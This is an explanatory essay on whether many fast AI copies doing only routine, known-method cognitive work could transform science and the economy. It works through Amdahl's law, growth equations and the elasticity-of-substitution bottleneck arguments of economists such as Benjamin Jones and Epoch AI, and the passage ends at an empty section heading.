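# What fast and abundant routine cognitive labor could do for science and the economy without new ideas

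## What routine cognitive labor is, and what speed and copying change

Routine cognitive labor is mental work that follows a method competent people already know, whether or not the work is easy. It includes bookkeeping and much programming, legal research, medicine and laboratory analysis. The supply of such work has always been limited, because a human worker takes decades to raise and train and can then do only one thing at a time. But once an AI system can do a task, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and each copy can often work faster than a person.

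Researchers disagree about how much would follow from that. Much of the discussion of advanced AI concerns systems of exceptional ability. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, explain the phrase as meaning millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. A more modest claim is that very many fast AI copies could transform science and the economy even if they did only work that people already know how to do.

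### Routine does not mean easy

Routine cognitive labor can demand training, patience and care, but nobody has to think of a new way to do it. To port a large program from an old programming language to a new one, programmers read the old code, write the equivalent, run both versions on the same inputs, and trace every difference to its cause. They know how to do this, but it can still take a skilled team years. Medical reviewers who want to know whether a treatment works may have to judge thousands of abstracts against a fixed list of criteria, then read in full the papers that meet them. A mathematician who has reduced a theorem to two thousand separate cases knows how to settle each one but dreads doing it.

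Economists often use "routine" more narrowly. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace workers in tasks a machine can do by following explicit rules, and complement them in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication. By that definition, diagnosis is often nonroutine, because a doctor may be unable to state the rules she uses to recognize a disease. In the wider sense used here, it is routine whenever colleagues with the same training would do it the same way. Statistics about "routine jobs" from this literature therefore probably leave out much of the work discussed here.

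The wider sense is close to the one in the economic model of *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025). Its routine workers apply existing knowledge, and the examples are skilled people, such as medical residents making standard diagnoses, paralegals applying precedent to ordinary cases, and software developers implementing known algorithms. Its "genius" workers create new knowledge. The model places all questions on a line, including one whose answer everybody knows. A routine worker extrapolates from that answer, and her uncertainty grows with distance. The value of her answer falls linearly until it is worth no more than not answering, and beyond that point she declines to answer. A genius finds the exact answer at any distance, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. Genius therefore adds the most at the edge of the routine workers' range or somewhat inside it,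 because extrapolation is nearly as good close to the known answer and the genius's costs offset the gain far from it.

The model reveals little about the effects of abundant routine labor, because Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume enough routine workers from the start to take on every question within their range, so another million would add nothing. Abundant routine labor could be transformative only if, in the real world, a great many questions within reach of known methods go unanswered because nobody has the time. The model's routine workers also only make estimates, whereas the mathematician with two thousand cases would follow a long, familiar procedure to an exact answer that nobody had before.

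### New results and new methods

People arguing about AI and discovery often confuse new results with new methods. A new result is an answer nobody had or expected, whatever method produced it, while a method is new if competent people had not thought of solving the problem that way.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb retell a story about the mathematician John von Neumann that helps to separate them. Two cyclists start twenty miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles an hour until they collide. The problem is to find how far the fly travels. The slow way is to add up its trips of 12 miles, 2.4 miles, 0.48 miles and so on, each a fifth of the one before, for a total of 15. The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. Von Neumann answered instantly, and when the disappointed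 questioner said he must have known the trick, he replied that he had summed the series. The story is at least as much an example of someone applying a known method extraordinarily fast as it is of a genius working from first principles, which is how the three economists read it.

A student who sums the fly's trips today gets a known result by a known method. Whoever first noticed the one-hour shortcut had a new method for a known result, since anyone with enough patience could already get to 15. Leonhard Euler reached a new result by a new method in the 1730s, when he proved that no walk through the town of Königsberg could cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. He ignored the layout of the streets and counted how many bridges touched each piece of land. A clerk could have reached the same new result by a known method, by trying all 5,040 possible orders of the seven bridges.

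So the fact that an AI system applies only known methods does not show that its results will be unsurprising. Nor does a surprising result show that the system was inventive. The Königsberg case has something for the other side too. With thirty bridges in place of seven, the number of orders exceeds 10^32, and no number of clerks could try them all, while Euler's count takes a few minutes. A new method can bring within reach a whole class of problems that brute repetition will never get to. (It also becomes routine once people have learned it. Students now do Euler's count as an exercise.)

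### How large a change counts as transformative

"Transformative" AI has a historical definition and a growth-rate definition. The historical one comes from Karnofsky (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. He reserved the term for AI that sets off a change at least as big as the one that farming or industrialization brought. Readers tend to take it to mean something much smaller. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, attributes part of the confusion to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", and charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the scale he means. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

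The definition is vivid but hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that Karnofsky gave examples of advances that might qualify, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but argues that it is far from clear what it would take for such advances to cause a change on that scale.

Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. He asks whether it could grow by 30% a year, doubling every two or three years, which he calls explosive growth.

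Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set a lower bar in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. They use total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call AI transformative if it raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. If that average is 1% a year, productivity would double every 14 to 23 years instead of about every 70. That would be an enormous change, but economic growth could still be far below Davidson's 30%. One of several routes to such growth in their definition is for AI to make cognitive labor much more abundant relative to other inputs, which requires no new ideas.

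"Transformative" here means changing society or growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some of the disagreement over whether routine labor could be transformative is about how large a change counts.

### Speed, copies and Amdahl's law

An AI company can add cognitive labor by making each copy faster or by running more copies. Serial speed is how fast one worker or AI copy completes steps that must be done in order. Parallel copies are instances of the same system working at the same time.

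Extra copies help only where someone can divide the work. A thousand copies can screen ten thousand abstracts in the time one copy needs for ten, because each abstract can be judged independently. They are of little use to a programmer looking for a single bug if she needs the result of each test to choose the next one. A copy that thinks thirty times faster would help her a great deal, at least until she has to wait for a test to run.

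Gene Amdahl, then an engineer at IBM, estimated that keeping track of data took up 40% of the instructions that computers executed in ordinary use (Amdahl 1967). This housekeeping seemed sequential by nature. He thought engineers building a specialized machine might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. If 20% of a job must be done sequentially, even infinitely many processors can make the job only five times faster, and Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

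His paper has no equation, but the one that now carries his name is short. Let a project take one unit of time, let p be the share of it that somebody manages to speed up, and let s be the factor by which they speed it up. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the rest now takes p/s. The project as a whole goes faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

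Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) discussed a scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee of an AI company and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. If the copies could do 80% of the work in a 100-day project, they would finish that part in about two hours. The other 20 days would remain, so the project would go about 5 times faster. If the copies could do 99% of the work, the project would take one day plus a little under three hours, which is about 90 times faster.

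| Share of the project sped up | 30 times faster (speed alone) | 900 times faster (speed and copies) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 12 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 23 | 90 | 100 |

If AI can do 80% of a research project, speed alone makes the project 4.4 times faster, which is nearly all the possible gain, and the other 29 copies raise that to 5. If AI can do 99%, the other copies nearly quadruple the gain from speed. On this arithmetic, whether AI can do 80% or 99% of a project matters far more than whether there are thirty copies or thirty thousand.

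The factor of 900 is generous because it assumes that thirty copies can split everything they work on. One researcher in the Forethought interviews worried that copies might "just create more work for each other", for instance by having to review one another's code. Suppose that 1% of a project stays at human pace, 9% is thinking that has to happen in sequence, and 90% can be split fully among the copies. The sequential thinking goes only 30 times faster, so the project goes about 70 times faster, compared with 90 if everything but the 1% could be split.

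### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law describes a fixed project with fixed steps. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, thought this was the wrong picture. His paper *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported on three physical simulations in which the serial part took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 on a machine with 1,024 processors, but his team measured speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

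Their results were consistent with Amdahl's law because they had made the problems bigger. Gustafson observed that people who get a more powerful computer rarely run the old calculation in less time. They use a finer grid or more time steps and let the machine run about as long as before. The parallel part of the job grows with the number of processors and the serial part hardly grows, so the serial share shrinks. Someone with a thousand tireless readers would likewise review 20,000 papers rather than review the same 200 faster.

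This only partly answers the skeptic. Gustafson's speed-up measures how much more work gets done in the same time, but a patient waiting for a particular drug cares how soon the original project ends, which Amdahl's law still limits. A review of 20,000 papers is also not a hundred times as valuable as a review of 200. It might change no conclusions, or it might catch a rare side effect that the smaller review could not have caught.

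The order of steps in a project can change too. If labor were cheap enough, a team that waits three weeks for a committee to choose among five designs could work out all five during the wait and discard four. Such changes take time because somebody has to redesign the workflow. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expect a similar delay even for AI geniuses, which managers will underuse at first because their workflows were built to get by without solving unusual problems.

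Cheap labor also changes which projects people attempt. Companies leave old software unported because the job costs more than it is worth, and many would do it at a hundredth of the cost. Labor would shift toward projects that are 99% routine thinking and away from those that are mostly waiting, so an average over today's mix of projects probably understates the gain. How far this shift can go across a whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another.

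Some hold that abundant routine work is enough to transform science and the economy, because so much valuable work needs only known methods and more hands. Economists such as Benjamin Jones reply that the slowest tasks limit overall progress, among them physical experiments, regulatory approval and getting people to adopt what others invent. Others hold that transformation needs solutions nobody anticipated, which no quantity of routine work will supply. These groups disagree about how much of the work is routine, whether judgment or experiments are the scarce input, how much more can be gained from existing knowledge, and what people have achieved by doing routine work on a very large scale.

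## The case that abundant routine work is enough

People who think abundant routine work could transform the world usually make one of two arguments. Some expect it to speed up research, which would then change everything else. Others think research matters less than the quantity of ordinary work, because most of what an economy produces comes from people doing jobs that somebody already knows how to do. Several well-known arguments of both kinds assume AI systems that also have new ideas, so they only partly support the claim that routine work is enough.

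### Drexler's argument from research tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler made a clear early version of this case, as it applies to research, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some task for a client, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He opposed the common picture of a single superintelligent agent that rewrites its own code. Because one of the tasks is to develop new services, the collection can expand until it covers almost anything people want done, without anyone building one system that can do everything.

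His argument that AI would speed up AI research has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The AI research tasks that people still do themselves are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks.

The conclusion follows, but the first step, which Drexler introduces with the words "by hypothesis", already assumes nearly all of it. Accepting that step means accepting that AI will do the inventive parts of research, since those are human tasks too, so the argument cannot show that routine work is enough. It also covers only AI research. The same logic would hold for biology, but the first step would then have to include pipetting and looking after mice, which take more than software.

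Drexler's account of the period before full automation is more useful here. By 2017 several teams had programs searching for better neural-network designs, training algorithms and settings. An engineer first had to define the search space, the set of designs the program could consider, for example by specifying the permitted building blocks and the ways to connect them. The program would then assemble candidates, train them, measure them and keep the best. The winner could be a design that no engineer would have drawn, so a known method could produce a new result.

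Drexler conceded that defining new search spaces and making fundamental innovations in architectures and training methods would depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought that trying out new components "can be routine, yet important". He quoted a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, that slightly new ideas can have a big impact if they work well together. On this view, machines greatly speed up the work of testing and combining people's insights.

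How much this would help depends on how many ideas are waiting to be tried. Suppose a laboratory's researchers have 100 ideas a month they would like to try and enough staff to try 10. Unlimited routine labor would let them try all 100. Their results would probably increase less than tenfold, because they presumably already try the 10 most promising ideas. After that, the laboratory could go only as fast as its people had new ideas. If they had only 12 ideas a month, they would gain very little. The case for a large speed-up before AI can invent therefore depends on a large backlog of untried ideas.

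The AI systems that work through such a backlog don't need to be versatile. Drexler treated developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips as separate, loosely connected tasks, none of which requires the ability to do every kind of task.

### What language models changed

Drexler's report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, he thought his abstract model fitted the new systems quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like the technology. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Developers still adapted such models to narrower roles, which made them cheaper and more reliable. They were also using language models to write training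 data for other language models, the kind of routine work he had in mind. But he acknowledged that the fast, self-reinforcing progress in basic research he had described had not yet happened.

Matthew Barnett, who also returned to the report after four years, agreed with much of it but thought that Drexler had missed foundation models, which are large systems that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to particular tasks. The report had given Barnett the impression that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each task, cheapest first, so that automation would spread slowly through the economy. In his invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation of it costs $1 billion. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion with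 separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

If adapting a model to a new task is cheap, the case for abundant routine labor is stronger, because companies can quickly automate thousands of dull tasks that would never have repaid the cost of a system of their own. But cheap adaptation also makes it less likely that AI labor will stay routine for long. A model that developers can adapt to almost any known task has learned much of how people think, and it would be odd if its abilities stopped exactly where known methods do. Purely routine AI labor may therefore last only a few years, unless invention turns out to be much harder for machines than everything else.

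Some people expect that phase to begin inside the AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that, within a year or two, the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, as the companies automate their own research and engineering. How much this larger workforce would speed up research depends on the backlog of ideas and on how well a hundred thousand AI copies can divide the work.

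### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a century's worth of technological progress would more likely than not happen within about a decade once AI systems contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They expect AI to reach that point, which they call parity, within two decades and perhaps much sooner.

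MacAskill and Moorhouse start by estimating that the number of AI researchers would grow about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4%. The computation used to train leading models has risen about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold a year, for a combined improvement of more than tenfold. They assume that developers could use all of this improvement to run about ten times as many copies each year on the same chips, at the same level of ability. In support, they note that the price of a given score on one broad test of language models fell about 500-fold in under three years. The stock of chips available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, which brings the total to 25-fold.

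They then ask how much research effort a century of progress takes, using a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. The power of −2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers makes progress about five times more slowly. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take as the normal pace. A century at that pace multiplies A by about 3.5.

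Fitting the century's progress into a decade would require technology to grow ten times as fast. The number of researchers would first have to jump about 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10, and then grow by 40% a year. That growth would multiply it by another 29 over ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. They calculate that without the initial jump, research effort would have to roughly double every year.

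Even their conservative case far exceeds that. They suppose that training runs stop growing, that algorithms improve more slowly than they do now, and that AI systems never set off a self-sustaining loop of improvements in AI software, though they give that loop roughly even odds. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which they equate with more than 300 years of progress. Solving their equation for smooth growth gives slightly less favorable figures, but the margin remains wide. Effort has to grow 2.2-fold a year to deliver the century of progress, and the conservative case yields about 280 years.

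Research also needs laboratories, equipment and manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by giving cognitive work a weight of 0.7, roughly labor's share of research spending, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. They add that researchers who cannot run enough experiments could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the ones they do run, reanalyze old data, and in some fields use simulations instead. Much of this is routine work in the sense used here, although designing a better experiment may also require a new idea.

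They acknowledge that their case weakens in one version of the model. Following a point by the economist Phil Trammell, they suppose that extra researchers take on the most divisible tasks first, so each further addition helps less and eventually everyone is waiting for experiments that must happen in order. In that version, ten million times as much research effort produces technological growth of 19.6% a year, above the 15% required for a tenfold speed-up. This result does not allow for ideas getting harder to find, and they write that the case no longer seems clear once it does.

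### If the copies have no ideas of their own

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI copies that are as good as human researchers, including at coming up with ideas. By parity they mean that AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, and they expect later systems to surpass the smartest people in nearly every field. Their estimate gives some support to the claim about routine work, because all of the 25-fold growth comes from adding copies rather than making them smarter. But the copies they add can do all of a researcher's thinking, not just the routine part.

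Amodei's "country of geniuses" assumes even more, and he expects much of the benefit to come through the geniuses' discoveries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* counts research in biology, neuroscience and economics as three of the five ways he thinks AI could help the world. Because he describes what quantity, speed and genius might achieve together, we can't tell from his scenario how much would remain without the genius.

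*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers on the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer among 299 respondents was that the argument had a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, unchanged since 2016. These answers don't show whether researchers think routine work alone would be enough, because doing nearly all research and development includes having the ideas.

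MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation can give a rough idea of how much depends on this. Suppose AI copies do only the routine half of the thinking in research (half is an illustrative guess), while the supply of human ideas and physical resources stays constant. If all thinking has a weight of 0.7, the routine half has a weight of 0.35. The first three rows of the table use the conservative case, in which AI labor grows fivefold a year for ten years.

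| What grows | What stays fixed | Years of normal progress in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| All research effort | Nothing | About 280 |
| All the thinking | Physical inputs | About 170 |
| Only the routine half of the thinking | Physical inputs and human ideas | About 60 |
| All the thinking, without limit, but it substitutes poorly for physical inputs | Physical inputs | About 40 |

Routine copies alone would produce sixty years of progress in ten, well short of a century but still about six times the normal pace. If the number of copies grew 25-fold a year instead of fivefold, the routine half would also produce about 170 years of progress.

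The last row shows how much such results depend on the assumed elasticity of substitution. The other three rows set it to one, which means that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. If thinking and physical inputs combined in the same way in research, even unlimited thinking of every kind, including genius, would produce only about 40 years of progress in a decade without more laboratories. Economists who model growth with bottlenecks think such low values are normal.

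### Ordinary jobs instead of research

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, thinks that Amodei and others focus too much on research. It estimates that privately funded research raised total factor productivity in the United States by only about 0.2% a year between 1988 and 2022. Adding publicly funded research brings the figure to about 0.4%. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so research accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of known methods.

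This is also an objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose equation attributes all productivity growth to researchers. If research accounts for only half of that growth, as Epoch AI estimates, then a vast increase in research effort would produce much less than the century of progress they project.

Epoch AI's main comparison uses the elasticity of output, which is the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. In the United States, this elasticity is about 0.6 for all labor, which Epoch AI estimates is about five times the elasticity for research and development. The country also spends about twenty times as much on all labor as on research labor. If those elasticities held for very large changes, ten times as much of all labor would multiply output by 10^0.6, or about 4, while ten times as much research would multiply it by about 1.3.

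These two figures can mislead, because ten times as much labor of every kind is far more work than ten times as much research. If labor in general has five times the effect but costs twenty times as much, an extra hour of research adds about four times as much to output as an extra hour of ordinary work. The first AI copies would therefore do more good in research. But research runs into diminishing returns sooner, since there is so much less of it. On Epoch AI's numbers, ordinary work becomes the better use of the whole AI workforce once that workforce can do about three-quarters as much as all human workers do now. Epoch AI also considers a figure of 0.3 for research, which assumes that research causes all productivity growth. With that figure, research stays the better use until the AI workforce is about eighteen times the size of the human one.

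The argument for broad automation is strongest when AI labor is abundant, the case considered here. Companies may also favor ordinary work over research well before that point because, as Epoch AI notes, most of the benefit of research goes to people other than those who pay for it.

Epoch AI doubts that AI would take over research before other work. It judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only 6 of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. By the time AI systems can do the whole job, Epoch AI argues, they will be able to do most other jobs too. These are Epoch AI's own guesses, and a task that takes more than reasoning can still be routine. The most important task on the list, following strict safety procedures when handling toxic materials, is highly routine, but an AI running in a data center cannot do it.

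### Labor that people can build

The economic argument for broad automation does not depend on better technology, and a simple production function shows why. Let output be

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor and A is the level of technology. If people double K and nothing else, output rises by only 32%, because each worker now has more machines than he can use well. If they double K and L together, output doubles. Ordinary economies can build capital as fast as they save, but the number of workers depends on births and migration. So once capital has run ahead of labor, living standards keep growing only if A does.

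Suppose now that an AI system can do any job a person can do, so that L becomes H + M, the number of humans plus the number of AI workers. People can build M, like K, out of what the economy produces. Once AI workers greatly outnumber humans, people can build nearly all of the capital and labor in the equation. Doubling both doubles output, which provides the resources for the next doubling. Growth then settles at a constant rate, even if technology never improves. That rate depends on how much people invest, how quickly equipment wears out and what an AI worker costs.

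Suppose that capital is now worth three years of output, that people invest a quarter of what they produce, and that a tenth of all equipment wears out every year. If building an AI worker costs as much as an average worker now produces in a year, the growth rate is slightly below zero, so the process cannot sustain itself. At 30% of that cost, the economy grows by about 7% a year, and at 10%, by about 23%, which is close to the rate that Davidson calls explosive. Growth therefore depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, even if the AI worker never does anything that a human could not.

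MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate even faster growth using a similar example. They consider a robot that costs $100,000 and works five times the hours of a person paid $50,000 a year, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. Even after running costs, it pays for itself in less than six months. That return cannot last as robots multiply, because each additional worker is worth less when workers are plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their figure holds only until the market saturates. In the production function above, robots at that price would eventually support growth of about 9% a year if people kept investing a quarter of output, and close to 30% if they invested half.

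This also explains why Epoch AI expects more from broad automation than from AI systems working only on AI software. It thinks those systems would soon run short of computing power, because thinking substitutes poorly for experiments. But it expects broad automation to speed up growth, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more. If people can build every input, they can expand them all together, and it hardly matters how poorly one substitutes for another. Epoch AI also expects a larger economy to become more productive through learning by doing, which would make growth accelerate. In the simple model above, growth only rises to a higher steady rate.

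Growth is very different in the production function if AI workers can do only some jobs. Suppose they can do all desk work but nothing else, and that desk work earns half of all pay. Output is then A × K^0.4 × M^0.3 × H^0.3, where M is desk labor and H is now the human labor that AI cannot replace. Doubling everything that people can build now raises output by only 62%. Each round of investment adds less growth than the one before, until growth fades because there are too few nurses, builders and electricians. The one-off gain could still be very large. A hundred times as much desk labor would multiply output by about 4 at first, and by 10 after people had built enough capital to match. If that took twenty years, the economy would grow by about 12% a year over that time, four times the recent pace of the world economy. This estimate is generous because it again assumes an elasticity of substitution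 of one.

Turning the one-off gain into lasting fast growth would also require machines that can do physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, and they expect better ones to come from the surge in research that AI researchers would bring about. Their version of labor that people can build like capital therefore depends on new ideas. Epoch AI's version requires less invention, since Epoch AI expects companies to automate more and more ordinary jobs as AI systems improve with more computing power. But its argument is also about systems that will one day do nearly every kind of work, which is much more than many fast copies doing routine desk work.

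## The economists' case that the slowest tasks set the pace

Most of the large estimates in the case for abundant labor come from setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, and many economists who study growth think the true value is lower. If the tasks in a project or an economy depend on one another, greatly speeding up some of them mostly shifts the bottleneck to the others, and the project or economy improves little faster than its slowest-improving tasks. Economists call these slow tasks weak links.

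In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what is now called the cost disease: when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow industries take up a growing share of spending. As machines made food cheaper, households spent a larger share of their income on schools and hospitals instead of buying ever more food. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper in which machines take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), AI that replaces people in generating ideas could in principle send growth toward infinity, but whatever is hard to improve still holds growth back. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, interprets the same paper to mean that explosive growth requires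 full automation, because rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain overall growth while essential tasks lag.

### What the elasticity does to the answer

Let a and b be the output of two tasks that matter equally. Their combined output is

Y = (½ a^θ + ½ b^θ)^(1/θ)

where θ measures how well one task can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − θ), so θ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

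When a = b = 1, Y is 1. Suppose the first task then becomes 900 times more productive, as in the scenario of thirty copies that each think thirty times as fast as a person. At an elasticity of 0.5, Y is 2 / (1/900 + 1), or just under 2, which is also the speedup Amdahl's law allows when half a job goes 900 times faster. At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes the square root of a × b, so Y is 30.

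| Elasticity of substitution | Output when one of two tasks becomes 900 times more productive | Output when it becomes infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | No limit |

These figures hold the time spent on each task fixed, but a sensible manager would adjust it. Suppose two workers began by splitting their time equally between the tasks. If the first task became 900 times faster, they would do best to spend only about 3% of their time on it and the rest on the slow one. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would then rise 3.7-fold, and it could not rise more than 4-fold however fast the first task became. At an elasticity of one, the best split stays half and half, so moving workers gains nothing.

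Weak links can limit gains across a whole economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report Charles Jones's finding that even infinite automation of all cognitive labor, which accounts for roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The formula above gives the same figure with a weight of one-third on cognitive labor and an elasticity of 0.5. This one-off gain is much smaller than the fourfold rise from a hundredfold increase in desk labor in the earlier example, where the elasticity was one.

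Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) built a model in which automation advances gradually in the production of both goods and ideas. According to Agrawal and colleagues, growth eventually speeds up, but output is only 4% above its old path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. That is less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year over the 40 years. Tasks that people still do, and that improve slowly, hold back total output. In 2024, Jones had considered AI raising growth to perhaps 10% a year, but only in a thought experiment about how much risk such growth would justify.

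### Benjamin Jones's three quantities

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress on some outcome if its machines improved. He treats AI as one research machine among others, such as microscopes and centrifuges. The gain depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) said that anyone who predicts what AI will do to a field has to take a stand on all three. To illustrate a bottleneck, he said that a cancer researcher who learns the shape of a protein may need a great deal more before a patient benefits.

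For his main examples, Jones takes an elasticity of 0.5 and supposes that a third of research spending goes on things other than labor, as American and international statistics suggest. If the laboratory's machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by

1 / (1 − ⅓)² = 2.25

The factor of 1.5 is squared because the laboratory gains twice. Its machine tasks no longer slow it down, which gives the first 1.5. It can also spend on people the third of its budget that used to go to machines, which gives the second. A single laboratory can hire those people, but the world as a whole could do so only if many more people became researchers. With a fixed number of researchers, the speed-up would stop at 1.5. Jones takes wages as given, which he considers a reasonable start because research is only about 3% of the economy.

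Even a 2.25-fold speedup is a generous estimate of AI's effect, because it also assumes infinitely good particle accelerators and buildings. If AI does only half of the non-labor tasks, infinite productivity at those tasks makes progress 1.44 times as fast.

The results become much larger when machines also take over tasks that people now do. The table applies Jones's formula to the case where machines start with half of all research tasks, a share he chose for illustration.

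| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as today's | Machines 900 times as productive | Infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 8.2 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 130 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | About 2,000 | No limit |

In the upper rows, the speedup depends mainly on how many more tasks the machines can take over, and hardly at all on whether they are 900 times as productive or infinitely so. Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times faster, and to do that at this elasticity, it would have to take over more than half of the tasks that researchers now do. He concludes that even Amodei's millions of geniuses would fall short if most of those tasks cannot be done on a computer.

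If half of what researchers do is routine, machines that do all of it would make research about eight times faster, even with strong bottlenecks. Doing those tasks more brilliantly would then add almost nothing. But the machines would have to do all the routine tasks, including any that involve handling equipment. The eightfold figure is also only the initial speed-up, and later gains would be smaller because ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances.

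Jones adds that bottlenecks probably arise again when the economy combines the results of different fields. Suppose half of all fields progressed ten times faster and the other half continued at their old pace. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the combined rate would be only 1.8 times the old one. So he expects the whole economy to accelerate tenfold only if AI removes the bottlenecks in a large share of all research.

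AI could still be important even if the slowest tasks limit growth. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results of these calculations depend on the elasticity. Benjamin Jones's best evidence for 0.5 is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found an elasticity below one in every field, typically about 0.5. But they estimated it from differences among researchers, so it may not describe what happens when machines replace people at some tasks.

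He also suggests checking whether progress exploded when some important research task became vastly easier. Inverting one large matrix by hand for a statistical analysis would take him his whole life, but his computer does it in a minute. Our understanding of economics has not improved at anything like that rate. He makes the same argument about telescopes and microscopes, which improved enormously on human eyesight. He thinks AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has likewise done little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole.

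The test is less informative when the task has a small weight. If matrix arithmetic had a weight of 5% in economic research, a billionfold improvement would make progress less than three times faster even at an elasticity of 1, because a billion to the power of 0.05 is 2.8. So the history of computing rules out abundant arithmetic replacing everything else, but it does not clearly distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one close to 1.

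The speedup probably also differs between fields. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modestly in particle physics or drug development, where much of the work is experiments.

### Duplication and the limits on dividing research

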